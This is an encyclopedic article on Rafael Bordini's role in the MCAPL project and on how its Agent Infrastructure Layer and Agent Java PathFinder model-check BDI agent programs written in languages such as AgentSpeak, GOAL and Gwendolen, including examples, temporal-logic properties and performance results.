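# Rafael Bordini and the MCAPL framework for verifying agent programs

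## Bordini's role and the ideas behind the framework

MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages) is an open-source framework for verifying programs that decide for themselves what to do next. These programs are written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, and MCAPL explores every possible run of a program to check whether a stated property always holds. Researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Durham began the project in 2006. They included Rafael Bordini, a Brazilian computer scientist who had already spent several years on verifying programs in a single language, AgentSpeak. The framework has two parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a Java toolkit for building interpreters, the programs that execute other programs. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) checks the agent programs and extends Java PathFinder (JPF), NASA's open-source checker for Java programs.

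Program verification usually checks only behaviour, such as whether a lift ever moves with its doors open. For software that chooses its own actions, the group also wanted to check the reasons for those actions. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, a 2008 conference paper by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, says that designers of such agents must consider "not just what they do but why they do it". The main example in *Model Checking Rational Agents*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004), is a Mars rover that should place its spectrometer arm on a rock only when it believes it is in the right position. A rover that skips this test may still get a good reading, and its outward behaviour that day would not show that the reading was luck. NASA's Sojourner rover had already once taken up the wrong position at a rock, collected no useful data there and never gone back.

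### Beliefs, goals and the reasoning cycle

A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The terms come from the philosophy and psychology of human action, but in an agent programming language each names a data structure that a programmer can inspect.

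AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is one such language. An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs and a set of plans. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003), in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP*, gave the example of an agent that books concert tickets. Its first plan reads:

`+concert(A,V) : likes(A) <- !book_tickets(A,V).`

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of a belief that artist A will play at venue V. Between the colon and the arrow stands the context, a condition on the agent's beliefs. The rest is the body, and the exclamation mark in it signals a goal to achieve. So when news of a concert comes in and the agent has the belief that it likes the artist, it takes on the goal of booking tickets. A second plan says how to pursue that goal if the phone is free:

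`+!book_tickets(A,V) : not busy(phone) <- call(V).`

(The original goes on to the booking itself and the choice of seats.)

An interpreter runs these plans by repeating a reasoning cycle. In the version of AgentSpeak that Bordini's group checked, the interpreter starts each cycle with the agent's messages. It then compares the percepts, which are information from the environment, with the stored beliefs. It adds new beliefs and deletes those that no longer hold, and each change creates an event. It takes the oldest event in the queue, looks for a plan with a matching trigger and a true context, and turns that plan into an intention. Finally, it selects one intention and carries out one step of it.

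In the first round, the ticket agent stores the belief about the concert, selects the first plan and produces the booking goal as a new event. In the second round, it selects the second plan and makes the call. If the phone is busy then, no plan applies, so the interpreter discards the event and the agent never calls. A programmer could easily overlook this outcome because it depends on the state of the phone in one round.

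### Model checking and temporal logic

Testing would find the problem only if someone thought to try a busy phone. Model checking automatically explores all the states a system can reach. The checker takes a finite description of the system and a property, and searches for a run in which the property is false. It reports any such run as a counterexample. If it completes the search without finding one, the property holds in every run of the described system. The drawback is that the state space, the set of all states the checker must explore, grows exponentially with the number of components running side by side.

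The properties are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about runs over time. Its operators include "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇. Bordini's group added operators for what an agent believes (Bel), desires (Des), intends (Int) and does (Does). Two of their properties for the ticket agent, which they label *i*, look like this for an artist a1 and a venue v1:

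□ ( Des *i* book_tickets(a1,v1) → Bel *i* likes(a1) )

□ ( Int *i* book_tickets(a1,v1) → ◇ Does *i* call(v1) )

The first formula concerns the agent's reasons and is true if, whenever the agent desires tickets for an artist, it believes that it likes that artist. If the programmer forgot the condition `likes(A)` in the first plan, the agent would still make ordinary phone calls, but this formula would be false. The second formula concerns consequences and is true if an agent that intends to book eventually calls the venue. It would be false if Des replaced Int, because of the busy phone.

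That difference rests on exact definitions, which Bordini, Fisher and colleagues set out in 2006 in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. An agent believes a formula if and only if the formula is in its belief base. It intends a formula if that formula is the goal of a plan it has adopted, including plans on hold until a subgoal gets its own plan. It desires whatever it intends, plus any goal still waiting in the event queue for a plan. The checker can therefore explain why an agent acted only by establishing which beliefs and goals the program held at the time. The property language has separate formulas about the environment for checking whether those beliefs were true.

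### The AgentSpeak work of 2003 to 2006

Bordini took a doctorate at University College London in 1999, according to the PUCRS profile *Rafael Heitor Bordini*. He did the AgentSpeak research at Liverpool on a Marie Curie fellowship from the European Community. His main co-authors were Michael Fisher and Michael Wooldridge, both at Liverpool, and Willem Visser, who worked on Java PathFinder at NASA's Ames Research Center. The group chose not to write its own model checker because some existing ones had been in development for more than a decade. Instead, it translated AgentSpeak programs into a form those tools could read, and the belief and goal operators into tests on the resulting data. The group called the toolset CASP, for Checking AgentSpeak Programs.

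CASP could translate agent programs into Promela, the input language of the Spin model checker, or into Java, for checking with JPF. Promela has no strings, so the translator replaced every name with a number, and it stored beliefs, events and intentions in message channels that served as lists. Promela also needs fixed sizes, so the user had to declare in advance the maximum number of beliefs, pending events, active plans and waiting messages that an agent would have. Verification stopped if a run exceeded the limit on active plans. Java's objects made the translation much simpler and removed most of these limits. With either target, the user had to write the agents' environment by hand in the checker's input language.

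A case study with two cleaning robots best shows what the method could find. On a five-by-five grid, one robot searches for garbage and carries it to a second robot, which stands at an incinerator and burns whatever arrives. The first robot's arm may fail up to twice before it grips a piece. Bordini and colleagues wrote six properties, and five of them held. The sixth failed, though it had looked obviously right: whenever the first robot believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. In the counterexample, the first robot drops the last piece at the incinerator, and the second burns it before the first has updated its beliefs. The first robot briefly still believes there is garbage where it stands, but that piece is gone and no more will arrive. The error was in the specification, not the program. Spin could find such a case because it tries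 every order in which the agents' steps can interleave.

The checks also exposed ordinary bugs. In an early version, one plan lacked its context, and the robot behaved inconsistently when it passed a second piece of garbage while already carrying one.

All this was on a very small scale, and it could still be slow. For one property, with two pieces of garbage in random places, Spin took about 66 seconds and JPF almost 19 hours, though with an older version of JPF. With the garbage in fixed places, Spin took about 5 seconds and JPF about 77. To shrink the state space, the group developed a slicing algorithm. Before translation, it removes the plans that cannot affect the property being checked. On a variant of the Mars rover program, it cut time and memory by 26 percent on average.

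CASP's second limitation, which mattered more for later work, was that it supported only AgentSpeak. Other BDI languages were in use, such as 3APL and Jadex, and each had its own rules for goals, plans and the reasoning cycle. In *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages* (2007), Dennis, Farwer and colleagues complained that there were too many such languages, often similar but subtly different, and that verification tools for them were rare. Anyone extending the AgentSpeak method to another language would have had to work out again how to represent that language's beliefs and goals in Spin or JPF.

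The Promela translation shows how fiddly this is. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the model must suspend the intention, record which intention raised the subgoal, leave its step counter unchanged, and resume it when the subgoal's plan has finished. A language that treats subgoals differently needs different code at each of these points. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, called such manual encoding "tedious and error-prone" and named it as a key motivation for the new framework. The errors are more serious than the tedium because, if the encoding departs from the language, the checker verifies a program slightly different from the one that will run, and its verdict may not carry over. The framework instead provides data structures and rules that many languages can share and that need preparing for model checking only once.

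### The MCAPL project and Bordini's part in it

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, supported MCAPL through a pair of grants to Durham and Liverpool. The project's web page, *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*, gives a planned length of 30 months from 1 September 2006. Bordini, by then a lecturer at Durham, was principal investigator there. Fisher held the same role at Liverpool, with Wooldridge as a further investigator. The postdoctoral researchers were Berndt Farwer at Durham and Louise Dennis and Matt Webster at Liverpool. The page presents the project as a continuation of the AgentSpeak work and cites five papers from that work, all with Bordini as first author.

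Bordini's name also comes first on the 2008 conference paper and on the chapter "Directions for Agent Model Checking" in *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems*, edited by Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer (2010). This may mean little, because the four names on both publications are in alphabetical order (Bordini, Dennis, Farwer, Fisher), as are the names on most of the AgentSpeak papers. Dennis comes first when the order isn't alphabetical. The 2007 design paper lists Dennis and Farwer before Bordini, and the long journal paper, published online in 2011 and in the journal's 2012 volume, lists Dennis first and Bordini last of four.

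The project page lists thirteen publications as outputs. Dennis is an author of all thirteen and Bordini of five, and Dennis alone wrote a 2007 technical report on the design and semantics of the AIL. These counts don't establish who had which idea, and a principal investigator may shape a project in ways that author lists don't show. The record does indicate that Bordini led the research at Durham and that the framework grew out of a line of work in which he had been consistently involved.

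Bordini moved back to Brazil at about the time the grants ran out. According to *Rafael H. Bordini*, an entry on the organisation-chart site The Org, his Durham post ended in January 2009 and he started at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul that July. The journal paper gives that university's address in Porto Alegre. In March 2012 he became an associate professor at PUCRS, a Catholic university in the same state. In 2019 he began an eleven-month stay in Europe to work with Viviana Mascardi in Genoa and with Wooldridge, who had moved to Oxford, according to PUCRS's *School of Technology faculty serves as Visiting Professor in Italy and UK* (2019). The Org lists him as head of AI at the company Nelogica since August 2023.

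Dennis continued to work on the software and is the sole author of *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer and Agent Java Pathfinder* (2018), which describes the released code. A later EPSRC project, Verifiable Autonomy, was then funding its development. By that time the package included several languages. The main ones were GOAL and Gwendolen, a BDI language that grew out of the AIL's design. Dennis is also the sole author of the current manual, *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, which accompanies a new release of the code. In it, Dennis credits seven EPSRC grants with keeping the framework going, beginning with the one Liverpool received in 2006.

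## How the Agent Infrastructure Layer runs programs from different languages

Every agent in the AIL is an object of the same Java class, whatever language its programmer used. An interpreter for a particular language extends this class. It may add fields or ignore some, and it defines how the fields change as the agent runs. The model checker can therefore find every agent's beliefs and intentions in the same place.

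### What an AIL agent contains

The MCAPL journal paper defines an agent as a tuple of ten parts. These include the agent's name, a belief base, which is the set of statements the agent holds true, and a rule base for drawing conclusions from them. In an example from the 2024 manual by Dennis, a rescue robot has a belief for each square of a grid and another for each square it has checked. One rule lets it conclude that a square still needs checking if the square is on the grid and the robot has no belief that it has checked it.

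The plan library holds the programmer's plans. The interpreter works on one intention at a time and keeps the others in a separate set. An inbox stores messages the agent has not yet processed, and an outbox stores messages it has sent. The agent's state also includes the plans that currently apply and the stage the agent has reached in its reasoning cycle. Goals are not stored separately because the AIL derives them from the intentions.

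### An intention as a table

An intention in the AIL is a table with four columns. The event is whatever gave rise to the row, such as a new belief or a commitment to a goal. The deed is a step that the agent plans to take, which may be an action, a change to its beliefs or a commitment to a further goal. Dennis and colleagues introduced the word "deed" in 2007 to cover everything that can appear in the body of a plan. The guard is a condition that must hold before the agent carries out the deed, and the unifier records the values of the variables.

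The journal paper's example is an agent that intends to clean a room. In words instead of the paper's symbols, and with `Room` as a variable, its intention looks like this:

| Event | Deed | Guard | Unifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal of cleaning | commit to going to `Room` | `Room` is dirty | `Room` = room1 |
| goal of cleaning | commit to vacuuming `Room` | always true | `Room` = room1 |

The interpreter works from the top row down. The agent will commit to going to room1, provided it believes that room1 is dirty, and then to vacuuming it. But suppose room1 is not dirty. The plan library contains a plan for that case:

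| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | the agent has committed to the goal of cleaning |
| Prefix | its next two deeds are to commit to going to `Room` and to vacuuming it |
| Guard | `Room` is not dirty |
| Body | commit to finding a dirty room, `Room2` |

The trigger matches the event in the top row, the prefix matches the deeds in the top two rows, and the guard holds, so the plan applies. The interpreter drops the two matching rows and adds one row for each deed in the plan's body. This body has only one deed, so the intention becomes:

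| Event | Deed | Guard | Unifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal of cleaning | commit to finding a dirty room, `Room2` | `Room` is not dirty | `Room` = room1 |

The agent still has the goal of cleaning, but it will now look for a dirty room first.

Most plans respond to an event that has no plan yet, which the AIL marks with ε in the deed column, rather than revising earlier steps in this way. If room1 had been dirty, the agent would have committed to the goal of going there, and a row with that goal as its event and ε as its deed would have appeared at the top of the table. Another plan in the example applies when the agent is on the ground floor and the room is upstairs. It replaces the ε row with two rows, one for going to the stairs and one for going on to the room. The original rows stay underneath, so the event column now contains both of the agent's current goals, going to the room and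 cleaning.

The table is more elaborate than any one language needs. AIL plans have a prefix because 3APL has rules that match the next few steps of an existing plan and replace them. AgentSpeak and 3APL check a plan's condition once, when the agent adopts the plan, whereas Jadex can require a condition to hold at every step. The guard column allows for both, since an AgentSpeak plan would have its condition in the first row and "always true" in the rest, and a Jadex plan would have the condition in every row. Dennis and colleagues accepted the repetition because they did not expect anyone to write these tables by hand.

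When an agent has several intentions, Gwendolen's interpreter carries out the top deed of each in turn, so one intention can interrupt another. In one of the manual's exercises, a rescue robot finds rubble and switches on its warning lights. Because an alarm has sounded, a second intention then sends the robot to a safe square, and it performs the lifting action only after it has left the rubble. A programmer can prevent this with a special deed that locks the first intention, so that the interpreter works on no other until a later deed unlocks it.

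### Building an interpreter from rules

A reasoning cycle in the AIL is a sequence of stages, each with one or more rules that may change the agent. Bordini and colleagues give the rule for adding a belief, leaving out the parts of the agent that it does not touch:

⟨BB, +b : I, S⟩ → ⟨BB ∪ {b}, I, S′⟩

On the left of the rule, the agent has belief base BB and is in stage S, and the next deed in its intention is +b, "add belief b". On the right, b has been added to the belief base, the deed has been removed from the intention, and the agent has moved to stage S′. The designer of an interpreter determines S and S′ by assigning the rule to a stage of the language's own cycle. In Java, a rule is a class with one method that checks whether the rule applies and another that makes the change.

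The journal paper lists 42 ready-made rules. Many are variants of one another, because languages differ on small points. For example, when an action fails, one rule ignores the failure, while another adds a row that records a problem with the goal, so that a plan can respond to it. A designer can use a variant, extend one or write a new rule. The designer must also extend the agent class and write a parser, which turns the text of a program into an agent.

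In its first version, the 2007 design, the AIL was a language in its own right, and its rules fixed a single cycle of six stages. The agent selected an intention, found the plans that applied, chose one, handled the top deed, took in percepts and dealt with its messages. Compilers were to translate programs from AgentSpeak and 3APL into this language. A year later, Bordini and colleagues reported that they had implemented the design and found it "too inflexible" for the reasoning cycles of some languages. They kept the data structures and made the rules optional.

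The abandoned language became Gwendolen, which still has the same six stages. Dennis and Farwer explain in *Gwendolen* (2008) that it served to test the AIL and to provide default rules for other languages. They say it is "not intended for use as an actual programming language", but most of the framework's later case studies use it.

Dennis and Fisher gave the new design its first real test in *Programming Verifiable Heterogeneous Agent Systems* (2008). They built interpreters for GOAL and SAAPL, the Simple Abstract Agent Programming Language, both of which came from other researchers. The data structures worked for both languages, but many of the ready-made rules still suited only Gwendolen. For example, the rule for adding a belief also started a new intention to announce the change, which SAAPL does not do. Dennis and Fisher replaced it with a simpler rule, and the later list of 42 rules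 includes a version of each.

### GOAL as a test case

GOAL has little in common with the AIL on the surface, since its semantics has no events or intentions. A GOAL agent has a set of beliefs, Σ, and a set of goals, Γ. It also has capabilities, which change its beliefs when used, and conditional actions of the form φ ▷ do(a). A conditional action allows the agent to use capability *a* if φ is true of its beliefs and goals and *a* is currently possible. After using a capability, the agent drops every goal that now follows from its beliefs.

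| In GOAL | In the AIL |
|---|---|
| Beliefs Σ | The belief base |
| Goals Γ | The achievement goals among the events of the intentions |
| Capability | A perform goal, with a plan whose body contains an optional action and the belief changes |
| Conditional action φ ▷ do(a) | A plan with φ as its guard |

The table relies on a distinction between two types of goal. An achievement goal is a belief the agent tries to acquire, such as that the room is clean, while a perform goal is only a series of steps to carry out. Capabilities are steps, so the designers turned them into perform goals. They then had to change the method that returns an agent's goals to skip perform goals, because otherwise the capabilities would have appeared in Γ.

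In one of Dennis and Fisher's test programs, a conditional action applies when the agent has the goal *g* and believes it can achieve *g*. The interpreter then puts the matching capability on the intention. A custom rule finds the plan for that capability and replaces the intention's top row with the plan's action and belief changes. In GOAL, all of a capability's belief changes happen together, but the AIL's rules make them one at a time. Dennis and Fisher therefore added a stage called Capability, which the agent leaves only when all the changes are complete.

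They also added one stage for perception and another for messages, which GOAL's published semantics did not cover. The semantics also did not specify which conditional action to choose when several apply. Their interpreter gives priority to those it has used least, because otherwise the same one could fire over and over.

The SAAPL interpreter took about a week to write and debug, and the GOAL interpreter about two weeks. The conditions were favourable, since Dennis had written the technical report on the AIL's design and both languages are small. SAAPL's entire published semantics consists of ten rules. Bordini and colleagues likewise wrote that "leaner" languages with simple semantics mostly fit into the framework quickly. These times are therefore a poor guide to how long a full-sized language such as Jason would take.

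### Three languages in one system

Dennis and Fisher then ran a Gwendolen agent, a SAAPL agent and a GOAL agent together in a simple version of the contract net, a protocol for sharing out tasks. The Gwendolen agent is the manager. It has two goals and asks the other agents in turn whether they can achieve them. An agent volunteers only if it can do the task, and the manager accepts the first offer. In a typical run, the manager first asks the SAAPL agent about the second goal, and the SAAPL agent replies "sorry".

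The checker only has to call each agent's own reasoning cycle, so it does not depend on the language the agent is written in. The agents must, however, share an environment and interpret messages the same way. SAAPL takes messages from a queue one at a time, while the AIL normally delivers them all at once, so Dennis and Fisher added a queue to the environment. They also settled on two types of message. "Tell" makes the receiver believe the content, and "perform" makes it adopt the content as a goal. Each of the three programs needed extra plans to give the messages these meanings, and GOAL, which has no perform goals, had to treat the content of every "perform" message as an achievement goal. According to the journal paper, running and verifying the mixed system was simple once the interpreters worked.

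### The missing proof

An interpreter, like the earlier hand-made translations, can depart from the language it is meant to run. In the journal paper, the group acknowledged that it had not ruled this out for GOAL. It used a variant of the published GOAL rules and had not proved the two sets equivalent, though it believed that the proofs "would not represent an insurmountable amount of work". It also had not verified that the Java classes implemented the rules correctly, which it described as a significant task in its own right.

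The 2008 interpreters could not have been proved equivalent to the original languages. Dennis and Fisher state that their SAAPL rules differ from the originals because they added a rule for actions and let Java's scheduler decide the order in which agents take turns. Their GOAL interpreter differed in how it dropped goals. If an agent adopted a goal while pursuing another, the interpreter could stack the new goal on top of the old one. Dropping the old goal then removed the new one too, even where GOAL's semantics would have kept it. Dennis and Fisher saw that they could easily avoid this by starting a separate intention for each adopted goal, and they wanted to make that change before attempting a proof.

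The AIL's interpreters can run agents in normal use as well as during verification. A GOAL program run this way uses largely the same code that the checker explored, although the MCAPL code repository contains faster versions of some methods that only the checker uses. If the program runs on GOAL's original platform instead, the verification result carries over only if the two interpreters behave alike. According to the manual, the program text is the same for both, but it can still run differently on each. Gwendolen largely avoids this problem because it grew out of the AIL and had no earlier platform to match.

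### Which languages the framework supports

By the time of the journal paper, the group had interpreters for Gwendolen, GOAL, SAAPL and another agent language, ORWELL, but described those for AgentSpeak and 3APL as still in development. These two languages had been the group's first targets in 2007, and Dennis and Farwer had reported work on them in 2008.

Neither is listed among the languages in the repository's current description or in the 2024 manual, and nor are SAAPL and ORWELL. The manual documents three languages: Gwendolen, GOAL and EASS. EASS (Engineering Autonomous Space Software) is a variant of Gwendolen for systems that combine an agent's reasoning with conventional control software. The package also includes several systems that the manual mentions but does not document, such as a version of Gwendolen for ethical reasoning, a reimplementation of HERA (a system for moral reasoning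 in robots), and tools for verifying BDIPython programs.

Of the three documented languages, only GOAL came from outside the project. AgentSpeak is not among them, which is surprising given the project's origins. AgentSpeak's users can connect an existing Java interpreter directly to the checker, but they then lose the efficiency gains of the AIL's data structures. They can instead rewrite the program in another language. To compare the new framework with the old AgentSpeak tools, the group translated the program for the two garbage-collecting robots into Gwendolen.

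## How Agent Java PathFinder checks a program, and what it costs

AJPF checks an agent program by running it repeatedly until it has followed every path the program can take. The programmer has to model only the environment. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the same code that will later control the agent. The check is done in advance, so it doesn't slow the running agent. The drawback is the time the check takes, which has ranged from seconds to days.

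### Running every path

JPF is a Java virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java. Unlike an ordinary one, it stores the current state whenever execution could continue in more than one way. It follows one option to its end, then returns to the stored state and tries the next. The agents, their interpreter and a Java environment that supplies their percepts all run on JPF. A controller repeatedly picks an agent and runs one round of its reasoning cycle.

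Languages such as Gwendolen generally make no random choices of their own, so a single agent in a fully predictable environment has only one run. Branches arise when several agents are active and any of them could go next. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), a scheduler keeps a list of active agents, and the checker tries each in turn. Branches also arise when the environment makes a random choice, such as whether a message gets through.

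Dennis gives a small example in the 2024 manual. Agent ag1 is holding a block and agent ag2 is holding a flag, and each puts down what it is holding. If ag1 puts down the block before ag2 puts down the flag, ag2 will pick up the block. A programmer who expects this to happen every time might write the property ◇ B(ag2, hold(block)), meaning that ag2 eventually believes it is holding the block.

### Searching for a violation

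To find a counterexample, AJPF negates the property and translates the result into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite set of states joined by arrows, with some states marked "accepting". Each state has conditions that the program must meet. The automaton accepts an infinite run of the program if it can follow the run while passing through an accepting state infinitely often. Because the automaton represents the negated property, it accepts exactly the runs that violate the original.

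In the example, the negated property is that ag2 never believes it is holding the block. Apart from its start, the automaton has one state, with an arrow back to itself and the condition that ag2 lacks this belief.

After each round of an agent's reasoning cycle, AJPF determines which of the property's basic statements are true and advances the automaton. It searches pairs made up of a program state and an automaton state. If the automaton has no state it can move to, nothing later on that branch can violate the property, so AJPF abandons the branch. This happens in the example as soon as ag2 believes it is holding the block, and the log then shows "Always True from Now On". If the search returns to an earlier pair on the same path and the loop contains an accepting state, the program could repeat that loop forever, so AJPF reports the path as a counterexample. It also reports a run that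 stops while the automaton is in an accepting state.

The example fails on the first path AJPF tries, which is seven states long. On this path, ag2 puts down the flag first, performs another action and goes to sleep. When ag1 puts down the block, ag2 wakes up but goes back to sleep without picking the block up. AJPF can record the choices that led to a failing path, so the programmer can replay it outside the checker.

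JPF's virtual machine is slow because it is itself a Java program running on an ordinary virtual machine. In the 2008 version of AJPF, the automaton ran inside JPF's machine alongside the agents. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes a later version that runs the automaton on the faster, ordinary machine. A component called a listener, also on the ordinary machine, follows JPF's progress and builds a compact graph of the program's behaviour. Each state in the graph is only a number and a list of which statements are true. Small objects inside JPF's machine look up the agents' beliefs and goals and store each answer as true or false for the listener to read.

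The group had to write its own temporal-logic search because JPF had lost its support for LTL when it became open source. Dennis and colleagues tested the search against well-known pitfalls but concede that it offers "a much weaker level of assurance" of correctness than Spin, which has had decades of development. A mistake in the search could affect the verdict on any program in any of the framework's languages.

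### What a property can express

The property language has five basic formulas about agents and their environment:

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | Agent ag believes f, or f follows from its beliefs and rules |
| G(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals and ag has selected a plan for it |
| A(ag, f) | The last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it |
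| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

P is separate from B because an agent may fail to notice something it could perceive. The current version also has a formula for the intention to take a particular action.

Programmers combine these formulas with "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators □ (always), ◇ (eventually), U (until) and R (release). φ U ψ means that ψ becomes true at some point and φ holds until then. φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the moment φ becomes true, or forever if φ never does.

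The MCAPL journal paper checks the following property of a contract net, in which agent 1 is the manager and has a task g to hand out:

□ ( G(ag3, respond(g, ag1)) → ◇ ( B(ag2, award(g)) ∨ A(ag3, a) ) )

In plain words, whenever agent 3 has the goal of responding to agent 1 about the task, eventually either agent 2 will believe it has been awarded the task or agent 3 will perform action a, which accomplishes the task.

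No operator may appear inside the brackets of B, G, I, A or P. A programmer therefore cannot write that agent 1 believes agent 2 believes the task is done, or that an agent believes it will eventually reach its destination. Agent languages seldom implement a full logic of belief, so AJPF treats each belief as a yes-or-no query to the interpreter. The property language also lacks LTL's "next" operator. Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* that it is not obvious what the next step of a BDI program is, and that leaving the operator out simplifies the search. Properties also cannot specify probabilities or deadlines, so "eventually" can mean after any number of steps.

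### Keeping the state space small

JPF counts everything in the Java program's memory as part of a state, so without further measures it would explore many states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the agents' reasoning.

AJPF reduces these with atomic sections, stretches of code in which JPF may not stop and branch. One such section is the agents' initialisation, which JPF would otherwise repeat many times, starting the agents in different orders. Bordini and colleagues found that making it atomic cut typical checking times by 30 to 40 percent.

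JPF also saves work through state matching, in which it compares each state it reaches with those it has already seen and turns back if it finds a match. A counter that goes up by one each cycle would prevent any match, even if the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions were the same as before. The AIL's classes therefore label such fields so that JPF ignores them. Sets also need a fixed order, because JPF would treat the same beliefs stored in two different orders as two different states.

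The group also chose to check properties only at the end of a reasoning cycle, not after every rule. This makes the state space much smaller, but AJPF does not detect changes within a cycle. If an agent acquires a belief and drops it again in the same cycle, the property that it never has that belief will pass. Bordini and colleagues leave it to users to avoid properties that depend on such intermediate changes. A setting described in the manual can further limit the checks to the points where JPF itself branches. Dennis warns that infrequent checks are a particular problem for intended actions, because the agent may have carried out the action and removed it from the intention before AJPF checks the property.

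In 2008, Bordini and colleagues measured the combined effect on a program in which one agent picks up a block. They checked that the agent eventually achieves this goal.

| | JPF without the optimisations | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 minutes 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| States visited | 11,080 | 11 |
| Java instructions executed | 235.6 million | 1.05 million |
| Maximum memory | 59 MB | 26 MB |

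They attribute the gain largely to atomic sections. Even with one agent, the agent and the environment run in separate threads, and JPF had been trying the many ways their instructions could interleave. AJPF removed an impressive amount of irrelevant detail in this test. But a program with 11 relevant states is tiny, and AJPF still executed almost 100,000 Java instructions per state.

### Speed on larger programs

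The MCAPL journal paper reports tests on several agents at once. For a contract net with three agents bidding for one task, checking each of six properties produced between 79 and 294 states. It made no difference whether a property was about goals or intentions, since "eventually agent 2 or agent 3 has the goal" and the same statement about intending it both took 79 states. The two largest state spaces, with 281 and 294 states, came from properties of the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows". Pruning probably explains much of the difference, because a plain "eventually" is settled once it comes true, whereas AJPF has to keep checking for new cases where a "whenever" might fail.

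The number of agents mattered far more. The group added agents one by one to the contract net, up to six, and to a series of auctions. In one auction, two agents that would have bid 100 and 150 pool their money to beat a bid of 200. In the most elaborate version, an agent that loses with a partner stops trusting that partner and looks for another. The state space grew exponentially with the number of agents. Checking was slow even when there were few states, because JPF has to execute so much Java to get from one state to the next.

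For the comparison with the AgentSpeak tools on the two garbage-collecting robots, the group chose the property that the first robot eventually intends to continue its check while believing that it is checking the grid's squares. The journal paper gives these results, with the older times rounded down:

| Checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, with the AgentSpeak translation | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
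| Older JPF, with the AgentSpeak translation | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF, with the program in Gwendolen | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF needed a tenth as many states as the older JPF but half as much time, so each state took about five times as long. The MCAPL paper cautions that the two JPF results are hard to compare because JPF had become much faster in the meantime. It concludes only that the general framework is unlikely to be less efficient than the tools for a single language. That is a reasonable conclusion from one test, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the AIL and how much from JPF. The difference between AJPF and Spin is too large for these doubts to affect that comparison.

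Yang and Holvoet, who built a competing checker for an extension of GOAL, still cite the 65 seconds and 9 hours as evidence that AJPF is slow in *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). They also describe a comparison in which a checker built directly on a GOAL interpreter was faster than AJPF on a single-agent block-stacking problem. Newer figures for AJPF are much better than those of 2012. A sample run in the manual, dated March 2023, verified that a medic agent never has a certain belief. It covered 2,055 new states in 14 seconds and used 2.4 GB of memory. That is almost 150 states a second, compared with fewer than one for the robots' program, but the comparison is rough because the programs and computers differ.

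### Exporting models to Spin and PRISM

AJPF explores the program again for every property, as Yang and Holvoet also point out. In 2013, Dennis, Fisher and Webster avoided this by following an idea from a tool for Brahms, another agent language. AJPF already builds a compact graph of the program, so they made it save the graph for other model checkers to use. For Spin, each state becomes a labelled place in a Promela program, with a "goto" for each transition.

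They tested this on an agent that leads a formation of four satellites. It assigns their positions and waits for replies, which may or may not arrive. The simplest property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Five harder versions added assumptions, such as that a satellite told its position will eventually be maintaining it, as far as the leader believes. The workshop paper and the later journal paper report these times for the first, fifth and sixth properties:

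| Property | AJPF alone, 2013 | With Spin, 2013 | AJPF alone, later | With Spin, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 19 s | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 5 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 37 s | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | failed | 9 min 13 s | failed | 22 min 27 s |

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues called the Spin route marginally more efficient. In the later paper they called it marginally less efficient because it was slightly slower on some properties. These small differences mean little, since the later times are about twice as long on a computer with the same specification. In both sets of results, Spin itself ran for less than half a minute. Nearly all the time went into building the graph, and using Spin cannot reduce that time when checking a single property.

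Building the graph in AJPF and checking it in Spin saves time when there are several properties. By the later timings, checking the first five one at a time in AJPF takes about 80 minutes. Building the graph once, with all the statements they need, and then running Spin five times would take about 23. Spin also handled the sixth property, on which AJPF ran out of stack space while building the automaton. However, AJPF must build the whole graph, because it cannot prune branches without a property to check. Anyone using the result to certify a system might also have to show that both tools are reliable.

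Unlike AJPF, PRISM is a probabilistic model checker. It has an operator, also written P, for the probability that a property holds. To supply the probabilities, Dennis, Fisher and Webster wrote a Java class called Choice for random events in the environment. In normal use, Choice picks one of several options according to their probabilities. During checking, it makes JPF try them all, and AJPF labels each branch with its probability.

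Their example is an unmanned aircraft that takes evasive action if it believes a collision is coming. Its sensor is only 90 percent reliable. AJPF can check that the aircraft evades whenever it has this belief, which is true however bad the sensor is. PRISM can calculate how likely the aircraft is to evade when a collision really is coming. The answer was 90 percent, which matches the sensor's reliability, so the example serves mainly as a test of the translation. The result was less obvious in a more complex version in the 2013 paper by Dennis and colleagues, where a navigation system could also tell the aircraft to land or change course and the probability fell to 30 percent.

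The extra step added little time. In the later paper, AJPF took between 1 and 19 seconds to build graphs of 16 to 408 states, and PRISM took 1.3 seconds for each. Yang and Holvoet object that these cases are rather simple. The manual gives a larger example, a rescue robot in an area where a building may collapse on someone. AJPF takes several minutes to build the graph of 3,546 states, and PRISM then calculates an 88 percent chance that the robot helps a person who is injured.

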